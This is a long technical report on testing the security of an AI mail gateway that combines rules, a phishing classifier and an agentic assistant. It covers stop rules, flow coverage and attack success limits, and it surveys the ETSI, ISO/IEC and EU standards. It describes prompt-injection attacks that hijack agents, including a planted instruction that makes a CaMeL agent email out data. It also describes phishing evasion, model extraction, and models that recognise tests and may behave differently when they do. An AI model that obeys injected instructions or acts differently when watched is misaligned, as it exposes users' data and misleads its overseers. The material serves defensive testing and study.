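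Even a small change of wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each harmful request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. These rewordings changed the user's request, so they don't prove that a new sentence in the developer's hidden instructions would have as large an effect. But both kinds of text are input to the same model, so it would be reckless to assume that the old limit still holds.

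After such a change, rerunning the old 300 emails is a good way to check whether familiar failures have returned. But if the developers have used those emails to improve the assistant, the emails are no longer a fair sample of attacks, and rerunning them does not restore the limit. Setting a new limit takes as many new attempts as the stop rule requires.

A shorter test can show whether something has gone badly wrong. If the change has raised the success rate to 5 percent, 59 independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. If the new rate is 1 percent, the chance is only 45 percent. The company can use such a test to block a bad update within minutes, but it should not release an update just because it passed.

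The estimate still holds after a change to the access rules if a solver proves that the old and new rules give the same decision on every request, because the test attacks would have had the same results. No comparable proof exists for a retrained classifier or a new language model. The estimate can also go out of date when the gateway hasn't changed, because attackers may learn a method that the testers did not have. The company should therefore give each limit an expiry date and retest sooner if someone publishes a stronger attack.

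## Systems that combine rules, neural networks and tools

Testers often attack one component at a time, so the connections between components can go untested. ETSI's 2024 report on security testing covers machine learning components. In it, ETSI notes that testers also have to check how these components work with the rest of a system, but leaves out integration testing. This is a large omission for the gateway, because its rules use the classifier's score in deciding which messages the assistant can read.

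### How two tested parts can fail together

Suppose a gateway has a rule that quarantines any message with a phishing score of at least 0.8. The classifier's test team counts a phishing message as caught if it scores at least 0.5. The rule engine's team sends one message that scores 0.9, which the gateway quarantines, and one that scores 0.1, which it delivers. These two tests cover both outcomes of the rule.

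An attacker's fake invoice scores 0.84. Changing "urgent payment" to "scheduled payment" lowers the score to 0.78, and the gateway delivers the invoice. Neither team would record a failure, because the classifier still flagged the invoice by its own team's standard and the rule worked as written.

The weakness lies between the two thresholds, where neither team has a test obligation. For each rule that reads the score, the tester can add four:

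- Reword phishing messages until their scores fall below the number in the rule.
- Try to push genuine mail above that number, for example with suspicious text that later replies will quote.
- Feed the rule missing and malformed scores. In standard computer arithmetic, the comparison "NaN is at least 0.8" is false, so a classifier that returns NaN gets the message delivered.
- Check the threshold again after retraining, because a new classifier may rank messages equally well but give them all lower scores.

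If 12 of the gateway's 400 rules read the score, this makes 48 interface obligations.

A robustness proof also has to use the rule's threshold. Suppose a verifier proves that no permitted change to a message can move its score by more than 0.1. If 9,800 of 10,000 phishing messages score at least 0.6, those messages cannot fall below the classifier's threshold of 0.5, and the classifier's certified accuracy is 98 percent. But the gateway's rule quarantines a message only if it scores at least 0.8, so only the 9,100 messages that score at least 0.9 are certain to stay in quarantine, and the certified share for the gateway is 91 percent.

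Separate tests of the classifier and the assistant leave a similar gap. Suppose the classifier lets through 50 of 1,000 hostile emails, and the assistant, tested alone on all 1,000, obeys 20. If the two results were independent, about one email would get past the classifier and be obeyed. But anywhere from none to all of the 20 could be among the 50, so the tester has to send the emails through the whole gateway to find the true number.

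Designers combine rules and networks in three main ways, each of which preserves a different guarantee. Rules can filter a network's input or output, a network can translate text into logic for a solver, and a symbolic program can limit what a language model may do.

### Rules that filter a network

Rules can guarantee a property of the system if it depends only on facts they can check without the neural network. For example, a rule can guarantee that no file larger than 10 MB leaves the company, however the assistant behaves, if it checks every outgoing file. A rule that relies on the classifier's score can't guarantee that no phishing reaches the accounts department. A rule that can read a label on each file can guarantee that no confidential file leaves the company, but the assistant could still copy the contents into an ordinary message.

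Rules can also check the form of a network's output. *Forethought* (2026) describes a system in which symbolic code checks every neural output against a stated set of conditions, called a contract. The paper uses "verification" to mean contract checking plus empirical validation, "not end-to-end formal correctness". For example, a contract might require a phishing score to be a number between 0 and 1. A wrongly low score of 0.1 for a phishing message would still satisfy it.

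### A network that translates text for a solver

Many company policies exist only as text, which a solver cannot read. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for language models, use a language model to translate ordinary language into SMT-LIB, a standard input format for solvers.

The solver's guarantee still holds for the resulting formula, but it does not show that the model translated the text correctly. Suppose the policy says that a contractor may send a file only if a manager has approved it. The correct formula is "sent implies approved", but a model that confuses "if" with "only if" would write "approved implies sent".

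| Manager approved | Contractor sent the file | Verdict of the correct formula | Verdict of the reversed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Complies | Complies |
| No | No | Complies | Complies |
| No | Yes | Violates | Complies |
| Yes | No | Complies | Violates |

Both formulas give the right verdict when a tester tries one approved file that is sent out and one unapproved file that is not. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites recent work on a learned checker for incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. A more basic precaution is to have a person write at least one permitted and one forbidden case for each sentence of the policy. The tester can also have the model translate several paraphrases of a sentence and use the solver to find a case where the resulting formulas give different verdicts, though this won't reveal a mistake that the model makes in every translation.

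Small error rates add up over a long policy. If the model translates each sentence correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 36 percent chance of translating a 50-sentence policy without a mistake.

*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in neural reasoning, argues that the guarantee of correctness holds when a language model translates and a sound solver makes the final check. If a learned judge makes that check instead, soundness becomes probabilistic. The paper cites a system that solved 95.08 percent of miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems. This result supports the claim about the solver, but it is little evidence of how well a system would translate a company's policy, because the miniF2F problems are already written in formal logic.

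An attacker may also be able to influence the facts that the solver uses. If a contractor's email says "the manager approved this file this morning" and the model translates that as "approved is true", even a correct formula will permit the file. For each fact in the formula, the tester should list who can write the text that the model takes it from. The company can remove this route by reading approvals from a log that only managers can change.

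### A program that limits a language model

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) leaves the language model free to misread an email but restricts what can follow. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, without seeing the contents of any mail. A quarantined model reads the mail but cannot call tools. An interpreter then carries out the plan. If an employee asks the assistant to send Carol a summary of the latest invoice, the plan might be:

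    invoice = find_mail("latest invoice")
    summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", invoice)
    send_mail(to="carol@example.com", text=summary)

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a fourth line to the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). If the plan has branches, untrusted text may still determine which one runs, but it cannot create a new one.

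The hidden instruction can change the account number in the summary, and Carol may then pay the wrong person. If the plan took the recipient's address from the invoice, the attacker could choose that address too. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or refuse each tool call. Such a policy can stop a private file from going to an unauthorised reader, but it cannot detect a false summary.

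This design has worked well against known attacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents, with little change in task performance.

The guarantee does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the planted text, into its instruction to the third agent. That agent's privileged model treated the text as part of a trusted request and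 added the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then measured attack success on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 percent with a new protocol that passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. A rate of 0.2 percent might satisfy a company's stop rule, but Peters-Gill and colleagues had already shown that an attack designed for the boundary between agents could succeed. Testers should therefore add a test obligation for every point where one agent's output becomes part of another's instructions.

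### Flow coverage

An assistant that reads untrusted text and calls tools needs a criterion that connects the text to the tool calls. Flow coverage requires a test for each path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. The gateway's assistant has four sources and five actions, which gives 20 paths. The suite in the table tests 12 of them.

| Source | Forward a file | Write to an outsider | Delete a file | Change a mailbox setting | Summarise for an employee |
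|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Supplier's hijacked account | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Shared folder | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Website | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Flow coverage is 12 of 20 paths, or 60 percent. The eight untested paths include everything an attacker could do through a website and every way to give an employee a false summary, so the company should publish the table along with the percentage.

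An attack's path can count as covered even if the attack fails, but the tester needs evidence that the assistant read the hostile text, that the action was available to it, and that the test oracle would have detected the action. Otherwise, a broken file-search tool could make the assistant look secure.

The score also depends on how finely the tester divides the paths. Hostile text might lead to an action directly, through a note the assistant saves to memory and reads a week later, or through another agent. Counting these routes separately gives 60 obligations, and the same 12 tests then cover 20 percent.

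Program analysis can help find the paths. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) studied 11 agents that load skills, which are packages of instructions that outsiders may have written. The researchers started from each function that performs a sensitive operation and traced its callers back. They found 1,566 paths and sorted them into 202 groups by function. Testing one path per group would cover every group but only 13 percent of the paths. The paths were only candidates, so the researchers still had to run tests to see which ones an attacker could use.

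### Coverage of tools and action sequences

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, derived test obligations from the declared structure of ten multi-agent systems. The 403 obligations covered 49 agents, 65 permitted pairs of agent and tool, 248 forbidden pairs, and 41 routes by which one agent can hand work to another. For each obligation, a language model had up to five attempts to write a request that would exercise it.

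The requests exercised 45 of the 65 permitted pairs (69 percent) and 31 of the 41 handovers (76 percent), according to the paper's detailed results, which add up correctly. The figures in the abstract are different (54 of 75 and 36 of 48). For 23 of the 248 forbidden pairs (9 percent), a request led the agent to attempt the forbidden call.

The other 225 pairs are harder to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh define a restriction as covered only if explicit evidence, such as a recorded refusal, shows that a test exercised it, because the absence of a call proves little. In these experiments, however, they counted only attempted calls. An agent that never attempted a forbidden call would score zero, so this count is unsuitable as a coverage target. The results also come from single runs with one small model and simulated tools.

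Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, used the sequence of an agent's tool calls to guide a search for attacks. They point out that an agent may run the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, so branch coverage misses the difference. Their program keeps a hostile prompt for further changes if it produces a new sequence of tool calls.

The evaluation used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with up to 100 runs for each. Against an agent that used GPT-4.1, the program achieved 70.7 percent of the attackers' goals at least once, compared with 37.7 percent for a search that ignored tool calls. Much of the gain came from better rewriting of the prompts, since the program still achieved 59.6 percent without feedback from tool calls. On the hardest goals, though, the feedback doubled the success rate from 21.6 to 43.3 percent.

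Like neuron coverage, tool sequences are more useful for finding attacks than for deciding when to stop testing. Zhang and colleagues record each call's arguments as well as its name, so opening a different file counts as a new sequence, and the number of possible sequences has no practical limit. Flow coverage has a fixed total, which makes it easier to use in a stop rule.

A test suite can also cover every path and still lack some kinds of unsafe behaviour. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) derived safety rules from existing benchmarks for agents and measured the share of newly generated unsafe cases that the rules did not cover. In an email setting with GPT-4o-mini, this share was 31.8 percent with the simplest generator and 56.4 percent with the paper's own generator. Since the better generator found a larger gap, even 56.4 percent may be an underestimate.

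### How strong the attack on each path must be

Weak attacks can make an AI agent look more secure than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and credited to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, the success rate rose to 81 percent. A tester could have covered the same paths with either set of attacks.

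Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five of the attackers' goals, from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. If every attack had a 57 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within 25, so some must have been much less likely to work than others. CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately, partly because stealing a user's files is more serious than sending a harmless email.

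Agents based on newer models can still be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, which ran the competition, gives the totals as 464 people and 272,000 attempts. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A company with little time to develop its own attacks can therefore start with ones that have worked on a robust model.

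The company should report an upper limit on the attack success rate for each path as well as the coverage score. By the rule of three, establishing a limit of 1 percent takes 300 independent failed attacks per path, or 6,000 for the gateway's 20 paths.

### Test environments that differ from real use

Testers usually attack a copy of the gateway, and each difference from the live system can bias the result. If the copy lacks the quarantine rule, the assistant receives hostile emails that the live gateway would have stopped, and the measured attack success rate is too high. If the copy gives the assistant fewer permissions, the rate is too low. Errors in the test environment can also bias the result. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, partly by fixing bugs in its standard attack scenarios.

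Simulated tools can also hide a failure. In one of Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiments, a tool returned malformed data and the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible answer. The agent still passed the test because it had called the right tool and had not crashed.

The company should list the known differences between the test copy and the live system, and say whether each is likely to raise or lower the attacks' success rate. It can then repeat a sample of the attacks on the live gateway with a harmless goal, such as making the assistant add a particular word to a draft. If the success rates differ clearly, the company should not apply the limit from the test copy to the live system.

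### Systems that recognise a test

An accurate copy is not enough if the assistant can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 language models by asking each one whether 746 transcripts came from tests (413) or real use (333). The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on ROC-AUC, the measure TrojAI used for its backdoor detectors, where guessing scores 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, so the problem will probably grow.

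A model that recognises a security test could bias the result in either direction. Li and colleagues note that such a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Suppose the assistant recognises four in five attacks as tests and refuses all of those. After 300 failed attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the attack success rate, but only 60 of those attacks tested how the assistant behaves in real use, so the correct limit is about 5 percent.

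It is less clear how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which does not show that a model would consider the question while reading someone's mail. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A tester cannot assume that recognition is harmless just because one study found little effect.

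ETSI warns about a more deliberate version of the problem, in which a developer designs a system to recognise the adversarial examples in a test environment and bypass its normal operation to pass. A supplier could do this with one rule that blocks any message containing the standard wording of a public benchmark's attacks. A developer who trains an assistant on those attacks might get much the same result without meaning to cheat. The tester should therefore keep some attacks secret and compare their success rate with that of the public ones.

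The tester can check whether signs of a test affect the assistant by sending each attack in two versions. One might come from an address that contains "test" and ask for a file called "canary", while the other uses ordinary names. If 3 of 300 attacks succeed in the first version and 12 of 300 in the second, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3 percent of the time. The company should then rely on the higher rate.

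Finding no gap is weaker evidence, because the assistant may recognise both versions as tests. Real conversations make more convincing tests, and researchers at OpenAI have proposed taking a real conversation and having a model rewrite the last reply. But when Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, the style of the model that wrote the original still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

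## What current methods and standards leave uncovered

A company can run thousands of tests on its gateway and still have no way to tell whether they are enough for a particular threat. A gap analysis shows where this is the case. The tester pairs each kind of component with each threat and asks five questions about the pair:

- Has anyone defined an adequacy criterion for it?
- Can a tester compute the criterion on a system of real size?
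- Has anyone validated it, by showing that better scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?
- Is there a justified threshold at which testing may stop?
- Does a standard require the criterion?

The order of the questions matters because each answer depends on the earlier ones. For example, neuron coverage of a phishing classifier is defined and easy to compute, but the validation studies do not support its use. Nobody could therefore justify a threshold for it, and a standard that required one would do little good. The first "no" also shows what kind of work is missing. A "no" means only that a search found nothing, so the tester should record the date and search again later.

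### Twenty-four pairs

The table applies the first four questions to four kinds of component and six threats. Evasion means getting a forbidden input past a component, which for a language model includes jailbreaks. Poisoning includes tampering with rules and lists as well as training data. Resource exhaustion means using up so much time, memory or money that the system stops serving other people.

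| Component | Threat | Closest criterion | Defined | Real size | Validated | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Evasion | A solver proves every security property | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Rules | Poisoning | A solver finds no unapproved change | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rules | Data leakage | A solver proves that only authorised readers get access | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
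| Rules | Model extraction | None | No | – | – | – |
| Rules | Prompt injection | Does not apply | – | – | – | – |
| Rules | Resource exhaustion | Self-referring rules run at several depths and over a cycle | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier | Evasion | Robust accuracy, bounded by attacks and proofs | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Classifier | Poisoning | Share of planted backdoors found | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
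| Classifier | Data leakage | Exposure of planted canaries | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Classifier | Model extraction | Agreement between a copy and the original | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier | Prompt injection | Does not apply | – | – | – | – |
| Classifier | Resource exhaustion | Time taken by the longest accepted messages | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Language model | Evasion | Upper limit on the attack success rate | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
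| Language model | Poisoning | Share of planted behaviours found | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Language model | Data leakage | Exposure of planted canaries | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Language model | Model extraction | None | No | – | – | – |
| Language model | Prompt injection | Upper limit on the success rate of each attack method | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Language model | Resource exhaustion | None | No | – | – | – |
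| Hybrid system | Evasion | Interface tests for every rule that reads a score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hybrid system | Poisoning | None | No | – | – | – |
| Hybrid system | Data leakage | Flow coverage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hybrid system | Model extraction | None | No | – | – | – |
| Hybrid system | Prompt injection | Flow coverage, with an upper limit for each path | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
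| Hybrid system | Resource exhaustion | None | No | – | – | – |

Prompt injection does not apply to the rule engine or the classifier because neither follows instructions in a message. Hidden text that lowers a phishing score counts as evasion instead. Six of the other 22 pairs of attack and system have no adequacy criterion. Four of those six involve model extraction or resource exhaustion in a language model or a hybrid system.

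None of the 16 criteria in the table has a plain "yes" for validation. The evidence usually comes from planted faults or from images, and an attacker may do something different. Only three criteria have a fully justified threshold, and all three use a solver to check rules. Their thresholds are easy to justify because a proof either succeeds or fails, and no unapproved change is acceptable. Attack success rates get a "partly" because the company can derive the required number of failed attacks from the risk it accepts, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack it sampled.

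The table has no column for the fifth question because the answer appears to be "no" in every row. Some standards require security testing, but none of the published ones described below ties a particular criterion to a particular threat.

Some empty cells are more dangerous than others. An outsider who can see which attachments arrive can find a size limit between 1 and 1,024 MB to the nearest megabyte by sending ten messages and halving the range each time. No criterion covers this kind of rule extraction, but this gap hardly matters if a solver has proved that the rules are safe, because the proof holds even against someone who has read them. The missing criterion for poisoning in hybrid systems is more serious. A few poisoned training messages could lower the phishing score of one supplier's mail to just below a quarantine rule's threshold, and the assistant would then read and act on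 that mail. Separate tests of the data, the rule and the assistant could all miss this.

### Model extraction

The simplest kind of phishing classifier shows how little it can take to reconstruct a model from its answers. Such a classifier adds up a weight for each suspicious word in a message, adds a constant, and turns the sum z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Anyone who sees the exact score can reverse this step:

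z = ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose an empty message scores 0.10, so z is −2.20, and a message containing only "invoice" scores 0.25, so z is −1.10. The weight of "invoice" is the difference, 1.10. If the classifier has weights for 1,000 words, 1,001 messages are enough to calculate every weight.

A neural network has no such simple solution. An outside attacker who sends messages to the gateway sees only whether each one arrives, but can still train a copy of the network on those messages and verdicts. To test for this, the tester does the same with a fixed number of queries and measures how often the copy agrees with the original on new messages.

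A copy can agree closely with the classifier and still be worthless. If the classifier passes 95 percent of ordinary mail, a copy that passes everything agrees with it on 95 percent of that mail. The tester learns more, and gives the company a finding it can act on, by measuring how much the copy helps an attacker evade the classifier. Suppose 5 percent of disguised phishing messages get past the classifier without a copy, and 30 percent do after the tester refines them against the copy. Extraction has then made evasion six times as successful.

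No comparable measure is ready for the assistant. The tester would have to compare tool calls instead of wording, as in differential testing, and would also need to know how often the assistant makes the same calls on a second run. If it does so only 70 percent of the time, the tester should not expect a copy to match it much more often.

Query limits slow the attack. At 100 queries a day per account, the 1,001 messages above take 11 days with one account and about one day with ten. Testers of extraction therefore have to assume how many queries the attacker can make, just as they assume a number of tries when they set a stop rule for other attacks.

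### Inputs that are expensive to answer

The company can at least derive a pass mark for resource exhaustion from its own capacity. Suppose the gateway can run 40 copies of the assistant at once and receives 20 messages a second. Each message can then take at most two seconds on average. An email that makes the assistant search every shared folder for 200 seconds uses as much capacity as 100 ordinary messages, and 40 such emails sent together would block the gateway for more than three minutes.

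Hybrid systems can also enter loops that no test of a single component would reveal. For example, an assistant might answer an automatic reply, which triggers another automatic reply, which the assistant answers too. Every message is harmless, and the rule engine handles each one correctly. A cap on replies per conversation stops this loop, and the tester can check the cap. But testers still have no rule for deciding when they have tried enough kinds of resource-intensive input.

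### What ETSI planned and what it published

Some of these gaps trace back to a plan that ETSI did not finish. In December 2019, ETSI listed what its guidelines for security testing of AI would cover. The table compares that list with TR 104 066, ETSI's report of July 2024.

| Planned in 2019 | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and subsymbolic AI | Machine-learning components only |
| Test data from a security point of view | A statement that testing should extend to training data, without a method |
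| Threats from ETSI's own threat ontology | Evasion attacks, with no reference to the ontology |
| Security test oracles | Several kinds |
| Test adequacy criteria | Coverage measures for neural networks, and robustness measures as stop criteria |
| Test goals for security attributes | A goal for the tester to choose before testing |
| A review of the state of the art and a gap analysis | A review of techniques, without a gap analysis |

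The loss of symbolic AI is the hardest to understand, since the theory of testing was much further advanced for rules than for networks. The group may have decided that existing guidance on software testing was enough. Even then, a tester would need to know how to apply that guidance to a rule engine, where counting lines of code is almost useless.

The attacks in the 2024 report are also narrower than the title suggests. ETSI compares 20 techniques for generating adversarial examples, 12 of which need full knowledge of the model. ETSI says that such examples can exist for any kind of data, but it explains most of the techniques with images. The report covers extraction, which means building a substitute model from queries, only as a way to prepare an evasion attack, and it offers no test for extraction itself. It does not mention prompt injection. Of the 24 pairs in the table, the techniques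 would mainly help with one, the evasion of a classifier.

ETSI advises that coverage metrics "should not be used solely", citing Dong and colleagues, and gives no threshold for them or for its robustness measures. Omitting thresholds was defensible in 2024, because nobody had the evidence to justify one, but it means that two companies can follow ETSI's report and stop testing at very different points.

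There is no sign that ETSI has revised its report. Catalogues in 2026 still listed the first version as current, and the newest documents on the page of the responsible committee, *TC SAI*, cover computing platforms, incident reporting and harm from generative AI. ETSI (2025) is a gap analysis that compares the European Union's AI Act with ETSI's work plan. It can show that a standard is missing, but not whether a test criterion works.

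### Broader guidance from ETSI

Another ETSI committee has covered some of what is missing. Its *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025) includes the advice on pairwise testing and has sections on system integration, poisoned training data, reverse engineering and denial-of-service attacks. It describes 11 test methods, from reviews to adversarial attacks, and treats the evaluation of exit criteria as a separate step in the test process. It also provides metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, according to *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped to write the report.

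TR 103 910 is a better starting point than the 2024 report for planning tests of a whole system. But it covers systems based on machine learning, so the gap on symbolic AI remains. It is also a technical report, so its guidance is not mandatory.

### A European standard that requires testing

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) contains requirements, which ETSI's standards mark with "shall". The standards use "should" for recommendations, which a company can skip.

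| Subject | What ETSI specifies in EN 304 223 | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers test models and systems as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| Testing before deployment | The organisation that runs the system tests it, with the developers' support | Shall |
| Models from elsewhere | Whoever intends to use a released model runs its evaluations again | Shall |
| Access through a programming interface | Developers apply controls, for example limits on the rate of queries | Shall |
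| Testers | Independent people with relevant skills | Should |
| Model extraction and leaks of training data | Developers check whether outputs allow reverse engineering | Should |
| Unintended influence over the system | Developers check whether outputs give users such influence | Should |
| Major updates | Developers test again as if the model were new | Should |

The company trains and runs its classifier, so it has the duties of both a developer and an operator. For the assistant, the supplier must test the model before releasing it, and the company must rerun evaluations and test the complete system before use. This division is sensible because the supplier cannot know which tools the company will connect.

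The standard doesn't specify an adequacy criterion or a number of tests. A company that sent ten hostile emails to its assistant and recorded the results could argue that it had tested before deployment. Even if all ten attacks failed, the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the attack success rate would be about 26 percent. The standard also only recommends retesting after major updates, which is too weak because such an update invalidates the earlier limit.

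ETSI addresses data poisoning by requiring records rather than tests. It notes that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from. These records help trace an attack once it is discovered, but they do not show whether one has occurred.

TS 104 216, a document on assessing conformity, could make the testing requirement more precise, but ETSI was still developing it, according to a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov. EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

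### The international series on AI testing

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) contains requirements and guidance for applying an existing series on software testing to AI. Testers following it choose techniques according to the system's risks. This is flexible enough for a rule engine, a classifier or both together, but two testers who rate the risks differently may choose different criteria.

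Three further parts could close particular gaps, though none was finished in the most recent listings:

- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft of Part 3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and includes the interaction between AI and other components. It could therefore help with hybrid systems.
- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Its scope promises guidance on planning and carrying out such attacks.
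- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* covers language models that answer prompts, with red teaming as one of its methods.

Work on agents began even more recently. In January 2026 a study group of the International Telecommunication Union announced a technical report on how to evaluate the security of agents (*LS/i on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA*, 2026). ISO/IEC is also preparing notes on applying the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, to AI.

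### The AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical level for any of these.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before placing them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a stop rule. It prevents providers from choosing the threshold after seeing the results, but they still set it themselves.

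These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the *National Law Review* reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary mail gateway is probably in neither group, but it might fall into the first if the company also used the assistant to evaluate its employees.

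The standard meant to put Article 15 into practice is still a draft. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) draft, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), went out for comment in May 2026. Danish Standards describes it as supporting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to the project page of DIN, the German standards institute (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal.

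That wording is much closer to an adequacy criterion than anything in EN 304 223. Its value will depend on whether the criteria concern results, such as how many attacks failed, or only whether a measure is in place. Comments can still change the criteria. If the European Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Because the law sets no numerical level, the standard would then largely determine what counts as enough.

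### American and community guidance

NIST's guidance is voluntary. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST asks organisations to evaluate and document the security and resilience of their systems. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists attacks to test, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, recommends adapting attacks to the system, repeating them, and reporting results for each attacker goal. These recommendations would make results more informative, but none sets an acceptable attack success rate. OWASP's list of ten risks for agents is also voluntary, and it helps testers decide what to test but not how much testing is enough.

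The table summarises the answers. "No" in the second column means that the document creates no duty to test.

| Document | Requires testing | Names a criterion | Gives a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI, TR 104 066 | No | Coverage and robustness measures | No |
| ETSI, TR 103 910 | No | Metrics and exit criteria | None that binds |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Yes, for those who adopt it | No | No |
| ISO/IEC, Part 2 | Yes, for those who adopt it | Techniques chosen by risk | None in its published scope |
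| ISO/IEC, Part 7 on red teaming | No, guidance in preparation | Not settled | Not settled |
| CEN, prEN 18282 | Not settled | "Objective criteria" promised | Not settled |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Metrics that the provider defines | Thresholds that the provider sets |
| NIST and CAISI guidance | No | Advice on attacks and reporting | No |
| OWASP's top ten for agents | No | No | No |

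### Whether to fix a threshold

These documents contain few numbers, and it is an open question whether a standard should contain them. One argument for fixed thresholds is that they make results easier to compare. Suppose one supplier reports no successes in 30 attacks on its assistant and another reports five successes in 3,000. The 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 9.5 percent for the first supplier and only about 0.35 percent for the second, although the first result looks better. If a standard required an upper limit below 1 percent, with the same attacks and confidence level for everyone, the second supplier would pass and the first would have to do more tests.

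Fixed thresholds also make a duty enforceable. An inspector can check whether a company ran 300 independent attacks, but would find it much harder to show that the company failed to reach an "appropriate" level it had defined itself. ETSI has operators choose controls in line with their corporate risk tolerance, but if the assistant leaks a customer's file, the customer suffers too and had no say in that tolerance. A regulator could take such losses into account when setting the threshold.

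Any fixed score gives people a reason to improve the score instead of the system. A company that needs 80 percent coverage can delete the test obligations it has not met, and one that needs a low attack success rate can choose weak attacks. In CAISI's tests, stronger attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11 to 81 percent. With a limit of 15 percent, the same agent would have passed under the weaker attacks and failed under the stronger ones. If the standard named the attacks to use, companies could not choose weak ones, but they could train their systems to resist the named attacks in particular.

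Attacks also change faster than standards do. EN 304 223 took eight months to go from a technical specification in April 2025 to a European Standard in December, even though the text already existed. MITRE's catalogue of attacks added 18 techniques in little more than one new version. Aviation can require MC/DC for critical software year after year because hazards such as weather do not change in response to the tests, as an attacker's methods can.

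In its specification TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) proposes replacing occasional audits of systems that keep changing with automated, continuous assessment. This would catch an update that weakens the assistant against known attacks, but it would not help against new ones unless somebody kept adding them to the assessment.

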